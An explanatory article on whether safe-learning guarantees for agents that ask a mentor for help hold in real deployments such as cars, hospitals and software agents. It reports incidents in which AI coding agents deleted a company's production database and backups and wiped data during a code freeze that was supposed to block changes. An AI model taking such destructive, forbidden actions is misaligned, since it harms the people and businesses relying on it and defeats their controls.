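# Do real deployments satisfy the assumptions behind safe-learning guarantees?

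## Irreversible mistakes and what the theorems promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action, the world changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have proved many theorems about such agents, typically limits on how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning. Nearly all of these theorems assume the agent can learn by trial and error, trying any action, even a terrible one, because it can make up the loss later.

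Some mistakes cannot be made up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving excellently afterwards. The paper calls any irreparable error a catastrophe, whatever its scale, so one botched operation on one patient qualifies. A small group of theorems covers worlds that contain catastrophes, and each holds only under certain conditions. Whether roads, hospitals and company servers meet those conditions is an empirical question.

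### The basic terms

A state is the situation the agent faces at one step. A car's state includes the position and speed of everything nearby, and a software agent's state includes the files, its instructions and its permissions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The mentor is a person or system that the agent can ask for help. Each request is called a query, and the mentor answers it with the action the mentor would take in the current state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps the agent acts for.

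Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected total reward when acting alone for T steps, minus the agent's expected total reward over T steps from the same starting state. Most of the literature compares the agent with the best possible policy instead. The mentor may be mediocre, so low regret in their work means only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and regret grows like the square root of T. Total regret is then 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so average regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Theorists call such an agent "no-regret", which is slightly misleading. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the agent can make any number of mistakes, some of them very serious,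 while its average regret still shrinks. They set a stricter target for catastrophes, requiring the agent's total extra risk over the whole horizon, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as the horizon grows.

### How ordinary guarantees permit trial and error

One way to make mistakes harmless is to assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. Theorists usually model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. In a "communicating" process, the agent can reach every state from every other, so mistakes "can always be undone", as Yu and Heidt (2026) write in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. They contrast this with "multichain" processes, in which an action can take the agent into a region it can't leave. For example, a robot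 that descends a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. Yu and Heidt consider essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions to be multichain.

Resets can also undo an agent's mistakes. Much training runs in episodes, and after each one a simulator or a technician puts everything back where it started. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much this hides. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table while the researchers shifted the goal closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the object ended up irretrievably on the floor in 10% of runs when the goal was farthest from the edge and 95% when it was closest. With resets, this never happened. The researchers then put a shelf just below the table edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in a permanent failure.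 The experiment was only a simulation, but the comparison is clean because the shelf changed only whether the arm could recover.

If every step has at least probability ε of causing irreversible failure, the chance of surviving t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. If ε is 0.001, an agent has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and less than a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. A reset every 100 steps limits the risk to about 10% per episode, and a failure in one episode doesn't carry over to the next.

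The least visible way theorists get around irreversible mistakes is through how they measure performance. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined an agent as asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as any agent could from its present position. As they noted, an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" state counts as optimal from then on, because no policy does any better there. According to Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, some regret bounds for episodic learning have the same feature. They compare each episode with the best policy given what the agent did in earlier episodes, so they don't count the harm from a trap it has already entered.

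### Heaven or Hell

Without one of these escapes, no learner can succeed on its own. Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts in a state with two untried actions. Action 1 leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and Action 2 leads to Hell, where reward is low forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent receives one unit less reward than the mentor on every step after the first, for a regret of T − 1 over T steps.

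Choosing at random does not help. If two worlds are identical except that the labels on the actions are swapped, and the agent picks Action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in one world and p(T − 1) in the other. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's expected loss is at least half of the possible gain, however long it runs. Kosoy makes the same point with a similar pair of worlds. If the agent does not know beforehand which action leads to the trap, every algorithm fails in at least one of them.

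Caution alone doesn't solve the problem either, at least for an agent that needs a guarantee of high reward. Trying a new action might lead to disaster, but avoiding it might mean missing out on much higher reward.

### The agent that must try everything

The forgiving definition requires only that the agent end up doing as well as possible from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this weaker guarantee is ruinous if it has to hold in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

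The argument starts from any course of action, such as an agent cutting its own power cable. Suppose the agent has tried it twelve times and will never try it again, though the opportunity keeps coming up. A second world matches the real one except that the thirteenth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it therefore passes up the maximal reward at every opportunity and never approaches the best achievable result, which breaks its guarantee. An agent can keep the guarantee in every world only if it never stops trying every course of action.

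If situations keep arising in which some course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε, the agent will take that course repeatedly, and its chance of surviving k such attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. So with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognizable chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, arguing that a real-world agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost most of its other abilities too. The proof also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the real environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever.

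This theorem applies only to agents whose guarantee holds in every computable environment, and it does not specify when the destruction will happen. An agent that weighs risks by its prior beliefs can eventually decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. AIXI, a well-known idealized agent of this type, may do this. It then loses the guarantee, but Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour is reasonable.

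### Three ways round the problem

Plaut and colleagues sort the existing theorems by what they add to make a guarantee possible. The largest group assumes that every error is recoverable, through resets, communicating processes or forgiving definitions of regret. That is reasonable for a board game, but in surgery it excludes the irreversible errors that a safety guarantee needs to cover.

In a smaller group, the designer supplies prior knowledge, either by telling the agent in advance which actions cause catastrophe or by giving it a policy already known to be safe. Even Yu and Heidt's method, which needs very little information about its environment, requires a map of which states can follow which. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge, and that the hard part is getting it into the machine, because much of it is intuitive and difficult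 to state formally.

That difficulty is the reason for the third way, which is to get outside help. In Heaven or Hell, a single query is enough because a competent mentor points to Action 1. Kosoy's agent hands a decision to a human advisor whenever it is unsure that its preferred action is safe. The theorem assumes that the advisor takes only safe actions and has at least some small probability of taking the best one. Cohen and colleagues built an idealized agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero.

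Kosoy's theorem covers only a finite number of states. An agent with enough time could ask about every one, but real situations do not repeat exactly. Plaut and colleagues give a guarantee that allows infinitely many states, which they believe is the first of its kind. Their agent asks when a state looks unfamiliar, and both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the horizon.

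### Three settings and five conditions

For cars and robots, the clearest example of an irreversible mistake is a collision. In clinical AI, the clearest examples are a treatment that does lasting harm and a diagnosis missed until it is too late for treatment to work.

Irreversible mistakes are less obvious with software agents, because computers are good at keeping copies. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent wiped the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that runs software for rental businesses, in April 2026. The outage lasted 30 hours. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that the incident ended well thanks to the cloud provider Railway. A deletion is a catastrophe only if no copy survives anywhere, and the agent may be unable to tell whether one does. Formal prohibitions do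 not always prevent such accidents. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to block all changes to live systems. Leaked secrets are worse, because no backup helps. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who cannot unread it.

All three settings could conceivably have a mentor, such as a backup driver, a supervising doctor, or an engineer who approves commands. The ask-for-help guarantee is meaningful in these settings only if five conditions hold.

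1. The mentor gives safe and consistent answers. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues treats the mentor as one fixed policy, with the same answer every time the same state comes up. It does not require that policy to be safe, but with a reckless mentor it promises only an agent that is about as reckless.
2. The answers arrive in time. In the model the agent sees the mentor's action before choosing its own, and the world waits.
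3. The mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent can learn. The agent must know this set of candidate policies in advance, and the set must not be so rich that no manageable number of examples could pick out the right one.
4. Similar situations call for similar actions. This is local generalization: what the mentor would do in one state is almost as safe in a state close by.
5. The agent has a working familiarity test, which means it can tell how far the current state lies from those in which it has already asked. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the system's experience, and they describe building one as a major open problem.

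They also assume that the agent sees the complete state, and they list this assumption among the work's limitations.

If one of these conditions fails, the proof no longer applies, but that does not necessarily make the system dangerous. The theorem shows only that the conditions are sufficient for safety, so an agent may be safe without meeting them. No theorem guarantees the safety of a careful human driver either, yet many people drive for decades without a serious crash.

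Plaut, Zhu and Russell's impossibility result describes the worst case. They proved that without a learnable class, for every algorithm that asks the mentor only sparingly, some combination of environment and mentor makes a catastrophe nearly certain. A particular hospital or stretch of road may be nothing like that combination, so one has to look at how a system performs there to find out how dangerous it is.

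The proof applies only to a specific algorithm, which Plaut and colleagues describe as not ready for practical use. A car that runs different software gets no guarantee from the proof, even on a road that satisfies all five conditions.

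## How the ask-for-help algorithm works and how fast its guarantee takes hold

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses a learner to predict what the mentor would do and a familiarity test to determine whether the agent may act on that prediction or must ask for help. The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the test limits how much risk each mistake can add. Multiplying the two limits bounds the total added risk.

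In a made-up example, a delivery robot stands at a kerb and chooses at each step whether to go or wait. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance to the nearest car and that car's speed, so each state is a point on a plane and n, the number of dimensions, is 2. The mentor is a remote operator.

### What the agent does on each step

The agent starts with a set of equally weighted candidate policies and an empty record, where it will store unfamiliar states and the mentor's answers. Each step then goes as follows.

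1. The agent observes the state.
2. The learner proposes an action, picking at random in proportion to the weight behind each one. If policies with 80% of the weight would wait here, it proposes waiting with probability 0.8.
3. The agent searches its record for states in which the mentor chose this same action and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If that distance is greater than a threshold, ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the answer to its record. (This ε is a distance, unlike the failure probability ε in the earlier survival examples.)
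5. If the distance is ε or less, the agent takes the proposed action.
6. Whatever the result of the test, the agent also treats the step as a lesson with probability k/T. In a lesson it learns the mentor's answer, and every candidate policy that disagrees loses about 63% of its weight relative to the others. Over T steps, this gives about k lessons.

Step 3 searches only the recorded states in which the operator chose the action the learner now proposes, and the proof depends on this. Suppose the operator once told the robot to wait for a car 30 metres away, and the learner later proposes going in almost the same situation. The old answer is not evidence that going is safe, however close the two states are. The robot asks for help unless the record also contains a nearby state in which the operator chose to go. The record starts empty, so the agent always asks on its first step.

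The lessons are necessary because the familiarity test triggers queries in unusual states, which reveal little about how well the learner predicts the mentor in ordinary ones. Since the lessons come at random, the learner's errors in them are a fair sample of its errors overall.

The algorithm doesn't make full use of the mentor's answers. The agent adds a lesson to its record only if the state was also unfamiliar, and it doesn't adjust the weights after an ordinary familiarity query. During a lesson in a familiar state, it carries out its own proposal when it could follow the mentor's answer. These choices keep the mathematics simple, but a practical system could use every answer both to extend the record and to adjust the weights.

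A harder practical problem is the number of candidate policies. The class of possible mentor policies may be infinite, so the algorithm works with a finite set of representatives. The proof guarantees that such a set exists with at most (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For d = 10 and a million steps, that limit is about 10^76. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm requires a lot of computation and point to techniques that might avoid listing the policies explicitly.

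The agent never observes rewards or probabilities of catastrophe, so all its feedback comes from the mentor. The basic version of the algorithm handles two actions. To handle more than two, the designer can run a separate copy of the learner for each action, with each copy predicting only whether the mentor would take its action.

### Why acting without asking adds little risk

Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the current step if the agent takes action a in state s, given that no catastrophe has happened so far. Let π^m(s) be the mentor's action in state s. The safety form of local generalization is the condition that, for every pair of states s and s′,

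|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between the states and L is a constant. The two terms on the left are the chances of avoiding catastrophe in s with the mentor's action for s and with the mentor's action for s′. If L is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the action for s′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

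When the agent acts without asking, its record contains a state s′ within distance ε of the current state in which the mentor took the same action. By the inequality, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore at most Lε below the mentor's. This limit holds on every step, even if the learner predicts the mentor's actions very badly.

The agent doesn't need to know L, or even the coordinates of the states. It does need correct distances to the nearest recorded states.

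### Few mistakes at a small cost each

The guarantee needs both the limit of Lε per mistake and a small number of mistakes. If L is 1 and ε is 0.01, a robot that makes a mistake on each of a million steps has a total limit of 10,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Even if mistakes are few, a single one could be fatal without the familiarity test.

A mistake is a step on which the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. If the mentor's policy belongs to the class and the class is learnable, a learner that is shown the mentor's action after every step makes only about d log T + 1/σ mistakes in T steps, where σ is the smoothness of the sequence of states. Candidates lose weight when they disagree with the mentor, so the one closest to the mentor's policy rarely loses any.

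An agent that is supposed to become self-sufficient can't ask for help on every step. Plaut and colleagues deal with this through two reductions, which are methods of converting any solution to one problem into a solution to another. The first takes any learner designed for constant feedback and runs it on the random lessons alone. This raises the limit on mistakes by a factor of T/k, because the learner can repeat an error many times before a lesson corrects it. The second adds the familiarity test to convert a learner that makes few mistakes into an agent with little added risk. Because both reductions work for a whole family of learners, the guarantee doesn't depend on the voting scheme described above.

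The designer still has to choose k and ε. Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For the delivery robot, with n = 2 and a million steps, k is 100,000 and ε is 0.01. Leaving aside L, d, the logarithm and σ, the limits are about 10 mistakes and a cost of 0.01 each, so the total added risk is at most 0.1. The general calculation is

T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes × T^(−1/(n+1)) per mistake = T^(−1/(2n+2))

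Total risk is lower for longer runs because the designer tunes each agent to its own horizon, T. Within a single run, risk still accumulates as the run goes on. For a run of 10^12 steps, the robot would use a threshold of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The limit on mistakes would rise from about 10 to about 100, but the most risk each could add would be a hundredth as large, so the total would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The agent therefore has to know T in advance. If it doesn't, a standard workaround is to guess a horizon, then double the guess and start again whenever the run outlasts it.

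A stricter threshold means more queries, so the proof must also limit their number. On some steps, the learner proposes the right action but the agent asks anyway because the state is unfamiliar. Any two such states with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a given space. If ε is 0.01, a square with sides of length 1 has room for roughly 100 × 100 = 10,000. In n dimensions, the number grows like (D/ε)^n, where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets.

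This counting argument doesn't cover wrong proposals, which can trigger repeated queries in the same spot, but the earlier limit on mistakes keeps the number of wrong proposals small. Adding the k random lessons gives the total.

### What can happen without a learnable class

The limit on mistakes requires a learnable class. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved their impossibility result for agents without a learnable class by constructing a world that looks harmless.

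Each state in this world is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a separate coin flip for each section determines which action is right. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and gradually gets riskier towards the middle, where it causes catastrophe with probability L/(2f). Because the risk changes gradually, local generalization holds. The mentor knows the result of every coin flip and never causes a catastrophe.

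An answer in one section gives no information about any other. If the agent makes Q queries and Q is much smaller than f, it has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The average wrong guess adds a risk of L/(4f), so over T steps the risks add up to roughly

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f)

The construction works only with the right number of sections. With as many sections as steps, each wrong guess adds so little that the sum stays at about L/8. With fewer sections than queries, the agent can learn them all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose a number in between, f = √(QT), which makes the sum (L/8)√(T/Q). If the share of steps on which the agent asks, Q/T, goes to zero, this sum grows without limit and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, even though the mentor's own chance is 100%.

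For example, suppose L is 1 and T is a million. An agent that asks 100 times faces 10,000 sections. Its wrong guesses carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and it makes about half a million of them. The risks add up to about 12.5, so its chance of getting through the run is roughly 4 in a million (e^−12.5). If it asks 10,000 times, the chance is about 30%.

The difficulty in this world comes from the mentor's policy, which has no pattern that carries over from one section to the next, and not from a hostile environment, a high number of dimensions or a careless mentor. As T grows, the number of sections grows, which raises the VC dimension of the class of all possible policies. Real mentors presumably follow more regular policies than a long series of coin flips, and the theorem does not apply to a mentor whose policy belongs to a learnable class.

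A deployment can also avoid the impossibility result if the agent keeps asking for help on a fixed share of its steps. If the robot consults its operator on one step in ten, √(T/Q) stays at about 3 however long the run, although the agent never becomes self-sufficient.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved a similar result for local generalization. If an action that is safe in one state can be certain to cause disaster in a neighboring state, a single wrong guess may be fatal, and a learnable class is no longer enough to keep an agent safe if it rarely asks for help.

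### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that stands still forever may avoid every catastrophe but earn nothing. The third reduction shows that the ask-for-help agent does better. Since the agent never observes μ, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The safety bound therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization, even one that counts failing to reach Heaven as a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues apply the bound to many such definitions to show that the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R on every step, where R is the limit on total added risk. With rewards between 0 and 1, being in worse states reduces the agent's reward by at most R per step, or TR over the run. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, choosing worse actions in those states adds at most R to the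 total loss. Regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R, so average regret per step shrinks about as fast as R. The argument requires an action borrowed from a nearby state to lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state, which is a stronger requirement than safety on a single step.

### How slowly the bounds shrink

The final bounds, up to a constant factor, are

total added risk: T^(−1/(2n+2)) × L(d log T + 1/σ)

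share of steps with a query: T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n)

where D^n stands for its average over possible runs. These hold for a class of finite VC dimension when the states have some smoothness. If an adversary can choose every state, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stronger requirement, and the terms with σ disappear.

Both bounds contain the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), and n has an enormous effect on it.

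| Dimensions (n) | Threshold ε at T = 1,000,000 | T^(−1/(2n+2)) at T = 1,000,000 | Steps needed to bring the factor to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10^6 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 10^16 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 10^102 |

The last column is 10^(2n+2). Seven dimensions cover only the joint angles of a seven-joint robot arm, leaving out the joints' speeds and the objects around the arm. At ten decisions a second, the 10^16 steps for seven dimensions would take about 32 million years. A car that tracks the position and velocity of twelve other road users needs 48 numbers.

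The factors in the table leave out the rest of each formula, which can be large. With d = 10 and a million steps, d log T is about 138. Even if the hidden constant is 1 and the smoothness term is negligible, the limit on added risk for the two-dimensional robot is about 14L, which is informative only if L is below about 0.07. The limit on queries can also be uninformative. At n = 7, even if no two states are more than 1 apart, the counting argument in the proof allows over 20 million familiarity queries per action in a run of a million steps, so it doesn't rule out a query at every step.

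The risk figures are upper bounds, so real performance may be much better. They apply to the worst environment that satisfies the conditions, and they assume that every mistake causes the full loss of Lε. In practice, the nearest recorded state will often be much closer than the threshold, and many mistakes will be harmless. Real states may also cluster in a small part of the space, so the algorithm would need to ask about fewer unfamiliar ones.

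This reasoning doesn't apply to the random lessons. With the published settings, the agent schedules a lesson with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) on every step, however easy the environment is. Over a million steps, it will therefore ask for help on at least about 42% of steps at n = 7 and 87% at n = 50. The familiarity test can only add more requests. A designer could schedule fewer lessons, but the proof would then allow more mistakes.

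The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell has a slightly lower limit on risk than the newer version, but it makes many more queries. Its risk factor is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and its query factor is T^(−1/(4n+2)). At n = 2 and a million steps, these are 0.06 and 0.25, compared with 0.10 for both in the newer version. At n = 7, they are 0.40 and 0.63.

With this style of proof, the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions, n, grows, whatever settings are chosen. The counting argument limits familiarity queries to about 1/ε^n, which is below T only if ε is larger than T^(−1/n). With ε that large, the limit on risk would be at least L × T^(−1/n) even if the learner made just one mistake. For a million steps and an L of 1, that is 0.14 at n = 7 and 0.76 at n = 50.

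The slow rates come mainly from having infinitely many states, and irreversibility adds little. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with exactly the same exponent in 2012 for worlds where every error is recoverable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. Their bound also depends exponentially on n, and they consider it most meaningful when n is low. Theorems for a finite number of states, such as Kosoy's, avoid this exponent, but their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which reaches ten million when each of seven dimensions is divided into ten intervals.

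Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear in T when n is large". They attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover the space, and to their agent learning only by asking. They propose giving the agent an initial data set, which would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could improve the bounds significantly. They leave this to future work, so their theorem does not show how much data the agent would need. For a car, the data might be recordings of human driving, but the drivers would have to make the same choices as the mentor. Recordings also contain far more ordinary traffic than strange situations, so the agent would probably still need to ask about the strange ones.

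## Whether the mentor gives safe and consistent answers

The ask-for-help theorem guarantees the agent's performance only relative to its mentor's, so the guarantee is little use if the mentor is reckless. If the mentor answers the same question differently on different days, or acts on information the agent doesn't have, the proof fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What a fallible mentor does to the guarantee

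Suppose the mentor makes an irreparable mistake with probability p on each step. Acting alone, the mentor avoids such a mistake for T steps with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is one in a million, the chance of avoiding one for a million steps is 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires p to be no more than about one in 100 million.

The agent adds risk on top of this. The limit on added risk falls as the horizon grows, but the mentor's own risk rises. The table shows both for the two-dimensional delivery robot with p at one in a million. As before, it omits L, d, the logarithm and σ, and assumes that the designer tunes the agent to each horizon.

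| Steps (T) | Mentor's own risk | Limit on added risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| 30,000 | 3.0% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 14.7% | 24.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% | 73.2% |

The sum is lowest at about 30,000 steps. In longer runs, the agent gets closer to a mentor who is increasingly likely to have failed.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". They also point out that their theorem limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe, even if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe.

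In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut similarly argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes domains without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to push companies to deploy unsupervised agents anyway, which is one reason he also studies agents without mentors.

The guarantee can also hold with a fallible mentor if we count harm differently. The survival calculation treats the first catastrophe as the end of the run. That suits a robot that can be destroyed only once, but a hospital carries on after a doctor harms a patient. Plaut and colleagues prove a second version of their safety bound, which adds up the risk on every step. They interpret it as a limit on total irreversible damage. If a doctor would harm five patients in a thousand, then under this version the agent will harm at most five plus a small extra number. The bound stays informative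 however many patients there are, although five harmed patients may still be too many.

### How safe real mentors are

Drivers have a tiny error rate per step. On US roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. At 30 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, that distance takes about 120 billion steps, so p for a fatal crash is around 10^−11. Over a million steps, or about 28 hours of driving, the chance of a fatal crash is roughly 1 in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would reach one expected death in about nine months.

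These figures understate the risk if a serious injury also counts as a catastrophe. They also average over all driving, most of which is routine. An agent that has learned the routine will ask mainly about strange situations, and a driver's overall record is weak evidence of how well the driver will answer in those.

Doctors' accuracy depends on the kind of case. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) introduced a study, published in *Science*, in which doctors and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program directs a simulated panel of clinical experts, which decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising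 its working diagnosis along the way.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to everyday emergency work. On the complex cases, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

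The complex cases were highly unusual and confusing, so 36% does not represent the accuracy of ordinary medical care. The doctors also worked alone, without the specialist teams available in a hospital. But an agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations would send its mentor an unusually difficult mix of cases. The gap between 22% and 36% also suggests that the same doctor can be a much better mentor with time to look things up.

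A wrong diagnosis isn't always a catastrophe, because a later test may correct it before the patient is harmed. The study measured accuracy on simulated cases and didn't follow any patients, so it doesn't provide a value for p. If, to take a made-up figure, one wrong diagnosis in a hundred caused lasting harm, a doctor who misdiagnosed 53% of patients would harm about 5 in every 1,000. The chance of seeing 1,000 patients without harming any would be about 0.5%, so the survival guarantee would offer almost no assurance, though the version that adds up harm would still be informative.

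With software agents, it's harder to say who the mentor is. In experiments Plaut describes with CoinRun, a simple video game, he and his collaborators could train an expert program and let it take over whenever the agent asked for help. But in ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which language models use software tools, they saw no obvious way to train an expert, so they gave the agent the option of quitting instead.

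The theorem's mentor shows the agent what to do, while an engineer who approves commands judges what the agent proposes. An engineer who would never write a command that deletes a live database might still approve one in the middle of a long script. Estimating p therefore requires knowing how often the engineer approves destructive commands, which depends partly on approval habits, and the engineer's own safety record isn't enough. A refusal also gives the agent less information than a demonstration, because it rules out one command without showing which one would be right.

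### When the system is already better than its mentor

If MAI-DxO's scores carried over to real patients, a guarantee of doing nearly as well as a doctor would seem to be of little use. Suppose the system and a doctor see the same 100 complex cases and achieve their average scores, so the system is right in 83 and the doctor in 36. An agent that always deferred to the doctor would lose the diagnoses that only the system gets right, which number at least 47, and gain those that only the doctor gets right, which number at most 17.

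The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would make this trade gradually. In each lesson, a candidate policy loses weight for disagreeing with the mentor, even when the policy is right. The proof limits the number of mistakes and counts every departure from the mentor's choice as one, so an agent that stayed within the limit over a long run would end up roughly as accurate as the doctor. Kosoy's proof, by contrast, allows an agent to surpass a safe advisor.

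Asking for help could still be useful if the agent asked only about cases where the doctor was more likely to be right. The familiarity test doesn't pick out those cases, since an unfamiliar case may be as hard or harder for the doctor.

A system with higher average accuracy can still cause more irreparable harm than its mentor. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gets 83 of 100 diagnoses right but recommends a fatal drug combination to one in 1,000 patients, while a doctor gets only 36 right but never recommends the combination. A guarantee about catastrophes concerns these deaths rather than average accuracy, and the Microsoft study didn't compare deaths. According to EconoTimes, the simulations did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes.

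The two results are compatible if the designer limits what the agent copies. An agent could rely on its own diagnosis and defer to the doctor on irreversible treatment. That would preserve the doctor's level of safety where nobody has yet shown the system to be better. The same division would make sense for a driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers overall but handles some rare situation badly. In both settings, though, the designer needs separate error rates for the mentor and the system in each kind of situation, not just overall averages.

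### Why the proof needs the same answer every time

Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow the dangers to vary somewhat from step to step, but they require the mentor to follow one fixed rule throughout the run.

The fixed rule allows a lower limit on mistakes, which for the delivery robot was about 10 in a million steps, leaving out the other factors. If no candidate policy always agrees with the mentor, standard learners are guaranteed only to make at most about √k more mistakes than the best candidate over k lessons. Plaut and colleagues say this limit is too weak for their final result.

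Converting the limit on extra mistakes from k lessons to T steps multiplies it by T/k, which gives T/√k. Even if every step is a lesson, that is √T, or 1,000 extra mistakes in the robot's million steps. With a familiarity threshold of 0.01 and an L of 1, the limit on the added risk from those mistakes is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the limit down to 0.1, the designer would have to tighten the threshold to 0.0001. A square with sides of length 1 has room for about 100 million states that far apart, 100 times the number of steps, so the proof could no longer rule out a request for help on every step.

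Inconsistency may do much less damage in practice if it consists of random slips. Suppose an operator presses the wrong button in 1% of lessons. The policy that matches the operator's normal behaviour will disagree with about 10 of every 1,000 answers, while a rival that differs from that policy in 5% of situations will disagree with about 59. Since each disagreement cuts a candidate's weight by 63%, the rival ends up with a negligible share of the vote. The agent learns the normal behaviour and ignores the slips, which probably makes it safer than the operator, though each difference from the operator counts as a mistake in the proof.

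The record of unfamiliar states has no such protection. If the operator answers wrongly by mistake when the robot asks about an unfamiliar state, the answer stays in the record permanently and makes the wrong action look familiar everywhere within the threshold distance. The robot will take that action only if the learner proposes it, so a single mistake doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

Systematic disagreement between mentors is more dangerous. Two operators might teach a robot to drive around a pillar, one always passing on the left and the other always on the right. Either policy is safe, and if the operators share the lessons equally, the two policies get about equal weight. But because the learner draws a new proposal on every step, it may steer left, then right, then left again, and hit the pillar. The designer could avoid this by choosing one operator or by including the operator's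 identity in the state. The second option makes the mentor's behaviour a fixed rule again, but it gives the agent more to learn.

### How much doctors differ

A Norwegian trial gives an idea of how much this could matter in a clinic. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel) and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Polyps are growths, some of which can become cancerous, so missing one may lead to irreparable harm.

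Before the doctors used any AI, the rates among the six experienced ones ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Chance doesn't explain a gap that wide, because the doctor with the lowest rate had performed 95 examinations, enough that luck would usually shift that rate by no more than about nine percentage points. If the doctors with the lowest and highest rates had examined the same patients, they would have reached different results for at least a quarter of them.

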